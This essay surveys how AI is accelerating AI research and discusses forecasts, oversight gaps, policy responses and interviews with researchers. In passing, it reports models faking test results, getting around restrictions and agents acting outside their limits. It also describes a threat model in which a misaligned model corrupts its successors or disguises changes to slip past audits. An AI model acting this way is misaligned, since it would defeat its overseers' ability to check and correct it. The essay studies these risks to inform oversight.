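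*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubled pace of AI progress could reflect a much larger gain in research productivity. Overall progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so AI may have to make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast to double the total. If labor and compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, labor must then become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. This is far below the 40-fold gain that Anthropic had thought necessary, but close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic employees informally report from the company's internal models.

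Cotra writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation from November 2026 leads to superintelligence within a year. Two data points can't establish whether they do. Another six months of measurements would help a lot, because the fastest curve in the table requires the pace to double again by April 2027. If Anthropic's progress were still only about twice as fast then as in 2025, that curve would be wrong. The three slower curves would still be possible, though a pace that doubles every year should have reached 2.8 times the 2025 level.

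### Forecasts and how they have fared

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. According to Davidson and Houlden, its median forecast was about eight months from an AI that codes better than any person to a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more months to superintelligence in every field. Their own model gives about a 20 percent chance of faster progress. No one can check these intervals yet, because no one has fully automated AI research.

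Evidence on the earlier part of the scenario is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's twofold speed-up arrived several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on the length of the tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, *AI 2027* implied tasks more than 100 times as long as those the companies report. Forecasts that convert benchmark scores into task lengths were too high by factors of 33 and 41. At OpenAI, the gap widened between June and October 2026.

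Both comparisons could be correct. An AI that needs frequent help can still speed up a project if it does many short tasks quickly, so a company's progress may exceed the forecast even if its AI is less independent than forecast. But if AI can handle only short tasks at that level of reliability, reinforcement learning and extra compute become more plausible causes of the speed-up.

Newer forecasts differ by years. In February 2026, Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* put nearly complete automation of AI research about six years away. Cotra's extrapolation from November puts superintelligence, a later milestone, in 2027. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

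After METR's report, Davidson expected full automation much sooner, because AI was already better at research and improving faster than Davidson had realized. Davidson only moderately raised the probability that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, and still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

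## What dangers arise when a system supplies most of the effort, and what could limit them?

If AI does most of the work on its own successors, people see less of that work, and a flaw in one model can affect the next. These problems could cause an AI company serious trouble even without an intelligence explosion. If progress does speed up, capabilities can also advance faster than safeguards, and a company with a small lead can end up far ahead.

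### People see less of the work

Suppose a company's staff do 100 units of work a year, however much AI they use. If $s$ is AI's share of all the work, then for each unit of human work AI does

$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

units. This is 1 at crossover, 3 when AI does 75 percent of the work, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. The amount each person would have to check therefore rises much faster than AI's share. Staff could do less research of their own and spend the time checking, but AI's share of the research would then be even higher.

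*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. Oversight means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it. Automation can widen the gap because AI produces more code and experiments that need checking, and because people who no longer do this work themselves lose the detailed knowledge that helps them notice mistakes.

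Some staff at AI companies describe reading or understanding less of the code they work with. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an Anthropic employee who has days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, reported barely looking at raw code anymore. Another, who posts as roon, wrote that staff now have to ask one copy of OpenAI's Astra model to read what another copy has produced, although people still read the code a generation or so earlier.

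These are only a few people's impressions. Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. That could mean the reviewers were overwhelmed, or that the code had fewer mistakes. A randomized experiment they cite, by Shen and Tamkin, gives clearer evidence. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. But a researcher who already knows a system well may lose less by delegating work on it.

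AI could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents more constantly than human employees would accept. Chan and colleagues compare AI to high-level programming languages, which spare people from writing machine code. Programmers rarely read the machine code their compilers produce, yet their software still does roughly what they intended, which is a good reason not to insist that people read everything.

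However, a compiler follows fixed rules that its developers can test, and a language model doesn't. A second model may also miss the first one's mistakes, as Zhou found with panels of AI judges. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. For now, AI reviewers can probably help people check more work, but they are a poor replacement for people who understand it.

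### A flaw can pass to the next model

A model can influence its successor only through the work it contributes. If it writes a tenth of the code and people check that code carefully, a flaw has few ways to reach the next model. There are many more ways if the model also writes the training tasks, grades the answers and reviews the results.

The most worrying flaw is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. This could also happen by accident. A model that prefers convincing answers to correct ones could reward its successor for being convincing, and the successor might then grade the next model the same way. Bodkin and colleagues point out that developers may not be able to detect such a flaw in a finished model, and that removing it can mean retraining the model.

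An example with invented numbers shows why human checking matters. Suppose each new model inherits a flaw unless reviewers catch it. If they have a 30 percent chance of catching it in each generation, it survives five generations with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent. If AI does so much of the work that their chance drops to 5 percent, the probability of survival rises to about 77 percent.

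The evidence so far is of behavior that could start such a chain. Researchers have caught models faking test results and getting around restrictions, and in 2026 AI agents at several organizations acted outside their limits, in some cases on other people's computer systems. None of this shows that a model has deliberately shaped its successor's goals.

It might be hard for a misaligned model to pass its goals on to its successor. Developers usually train a large new model from scratch, so it doesn't simply inherit the old model's goals, and each generation gives them another chance to fix known problems. The misaligned model would also need a reliable way to instill goals in another system, which human researchers still lack. These obstacles make deliberate corruption less likely in the near future, but they are less reassuring about accidental corruption, which requires no skill.

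### Capability can outrun safeguards

AI will probably speed up safety research too, which is the usual answer to worries about faster progress, but safeguards can still fall behind if AI does a larger share of the work on capabilities. Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people and does 90 percent of the work on a new capability but only half of the work on its safeguards. If each would take people a year alone, Amdahl's law implies that the capability now takes 2.3 months and the safeguards 6.6. The safeguards arrive more than five months sooner than they would have without AI, but about four months after the capability instead of at the same time.

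If AI did 90 percent of both safety work and capability work, safety work would not lag behind. The danger depends on whether AI's share grows more slowly in safety work. One reason to expect slower growth there is that safety is harder to measure than training speed, because a model that hides its misbehavior may look safer than it is. Anthropic's agents made rapid progress on supervising stronger models, but that safety problem had a clear measure of success.

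Some safeguards also depend on slow work outside the laboratory. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, where attack and defense are both mostly digital, defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Ord adds that companies need time to deliberate and the public needs time to understand what is happening. If each new model is a much bigger jump than the last, people have less chance to learn from the problems that moderately capable systems cause.

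These dangers don't depend on progress continuing to accelerate. As Ord notes, a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of ordinary progress into every year. But new technology of any kind needs experiments, materials and factories, which would slow many harmful uses of AI as well as many safeguards. A company can also choose to use its AI for safety work first. This may be the best response to the danger, though it would slow the company's progress on capabilities.

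### A small lead can widen

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If AI makes the leader ten times as fast, that gap grows from three months of progress to two and a half years of progress, measured at the ordinary pace. The second company will still reach the same point three months later, but the leader could do a lot in that time.

The risk of concentrated power also grows as AI does more of the work, because a project that needs fewer people has fewer who can object. Chan and colleagues warn that a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous systems with little outside control. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* extends the point to governments, which might need much less cooperation from their citizens if AI did the work of the state. A country that feared a rival's sudden lead might attack first.

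However, leads tend to shrink, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and researchers in different places often make the same discovery. The gap also narrows when the leader's progress slows, because the followers are still at the stage where progress is faster. A widening lead is therefore most dangerous if a strong acceleration continues long enough for the leader to turn that lead into lasting power.

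### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at the companies with the most advanced language models and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions about how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release such systems or keep them for themselves, what the risks were and what anyone could do about them.

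Twenty of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make other dangers from AI worse. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six raised concerns about the concentration of power.

The researchers disagreed more about whether an explosion would happen. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 mentioned technical limits that made them doubt explosive growth. Company researchers explained the disagreement by saying they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, while skeptics said companies have a financial reason to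 exaggerate.

Participants also disagreed about secrecy. According to the study's abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. The detailed results give a lower figure, half of the 20 who answered clearly.

The sample can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. They found many of the researchers through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations, so people who took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. The interviews also predate most of the 2026 evidence on automated research. The study is more useful for the reasons participants gave, especially for doubting simple rules.

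Field and colleagues asked researchers about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Opinion was split. One researcher objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare". Almost all favored more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

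### Finding out how fast the loop is running

A government or company could try to limit AI's share of the work, how fast each round of self-improvement runs, the compute that goes into research, or the capability a model may reach. It would need to know the current value of whatever it wanted to limit, and AI companies hold most of the relevant data.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how they divide spending and compute, how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often it tries to subvert the research. They also want separate figures for safety and capability research, which would show whether AI's share is growing faster in one than in the other. Companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments could publish industry-wide totals. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence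 explosion?*, current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify which figures companies must report.

Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The shorter the generation time, the less time people have to examine one system before it helps build the next. Generation time is also easier to measure than intelligence. But Ord cautions that a few measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because growth can change later.

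Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", which tests people instead of models. Independent auditors pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they carried out the work. They don't have to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that well. If they fail, work on that project stops until they understand it, and a unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release its work.

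Such a rule would let AI do a large share of the work as long as people could still follow it, so it would target the oversight gap more directly than a cap on AI-written code. Its main weakness is that a team might understand the stated purpose of every change and still miss one that an AI had disguised. It would also slow down the companies that adopted it relative to competitors that didn't have to.

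### Making each turn take longer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI.

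The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The company could still use the model for other work, including safety research, so the rule should also help safeguards catch up. A government agency could extend the waiting period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

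Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The comparison is slightly off because a control rod absorbs neutrons, which lowers the number $k$ that Yudkowsky used to describe the strength of the loop. A waiting period mainly lengthens the generation time and leaves the strength about the same. If each turn now takes 150 days, a 14-day wait lengthens it by at most 9 percent. If turns shrink to 30 days, the same wait adds up to 47 percent. The wait would therefore matter most if the loop became very fast. Ord's theorem implies that if every turn takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot grow past every finite level by a fixed date, although it could still rise enormously.

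Two sets of estimates suggest that the delay would be modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's figures for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same organization's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
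|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model, but Anthropic's rule covers only newly trained models that advance the frontier. A company could therefore keep improving scaffolds or the code that runs its models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations separated current models from dangerous ones, six such waits would total only 84 days.

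Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Again, research continues in the meantime, so the later training run can use whatever the researchers discover.

Amodei nevertheless called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgments can be right, since a six-week delay may use up much of a company's lead and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. The stated purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, so it is fairer to judge the delay by how Anthropic uses the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026)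 reports that the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. This can protect the public from misuse, but it doesn't stop the loop, because a model contributes to its successor through research inside the company. Some of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study pointed out that companies must divide limited compute between customers and research. A company that kept its best model to itself could use the chips that would have served customers to run more AI researchers, so a pause on releases might speed up the loop for a while. But the company would lose revenue and might eventually have to buy fewer chips.

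Restricting internal use therefore matters more for slowing the loop. Anthropic took a step in that direction when it delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is restricting internal use, which is one reason Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside every leading company, with roughly an employee's access.

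### Would a slowdown help rivals?

A company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said every company and country faces this problem. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

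Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it should be possible to build it safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, the United States could slow down for some months, but not several years, without falling behind.

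Lifland thinks several years are necessary, since researchers are not close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to slow China down. But he objects to Anthropic's plan to stay near the front to set a good example, since this also encourages its rivals to go faster.

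The disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If a few extra months are enough, one country can probably tolerate the delay. If it takes many years, a slowdown in one country would help only if it led to an agreement with other countries, which would require ways to verify what each country was doing.

### Limits on capability and proposed laws

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested in November that AI companies agree on limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would change over time.

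Their suggested measure, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity. If $\ell$ is a model's average loss in predicting text, its perplexity is $e^{\ell}$. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is hard to interpret without a fixed test text, because some text is much easier to predict than other text.

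Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI on such measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and the similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 support this. He also argued that companies could easily manipulate perplexity and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit could slow improvement through pretraining while the loop continued through reinforcement learning and better scaffolds.

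Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. This would limit research effort directly, whatever method the AI was trying to improve. If AI can learn almost as much from small experiments as from large ones, the cap would have to be much tighter to have the same effect.

No US federal law yet limits how fast AI capabilities may grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of December 4, none of which had passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but by then the company may already have used the model to build its successor.

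The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating the self-improvement loop. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that a badly designed law might let a government slow down every company except one it favored. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old rate.
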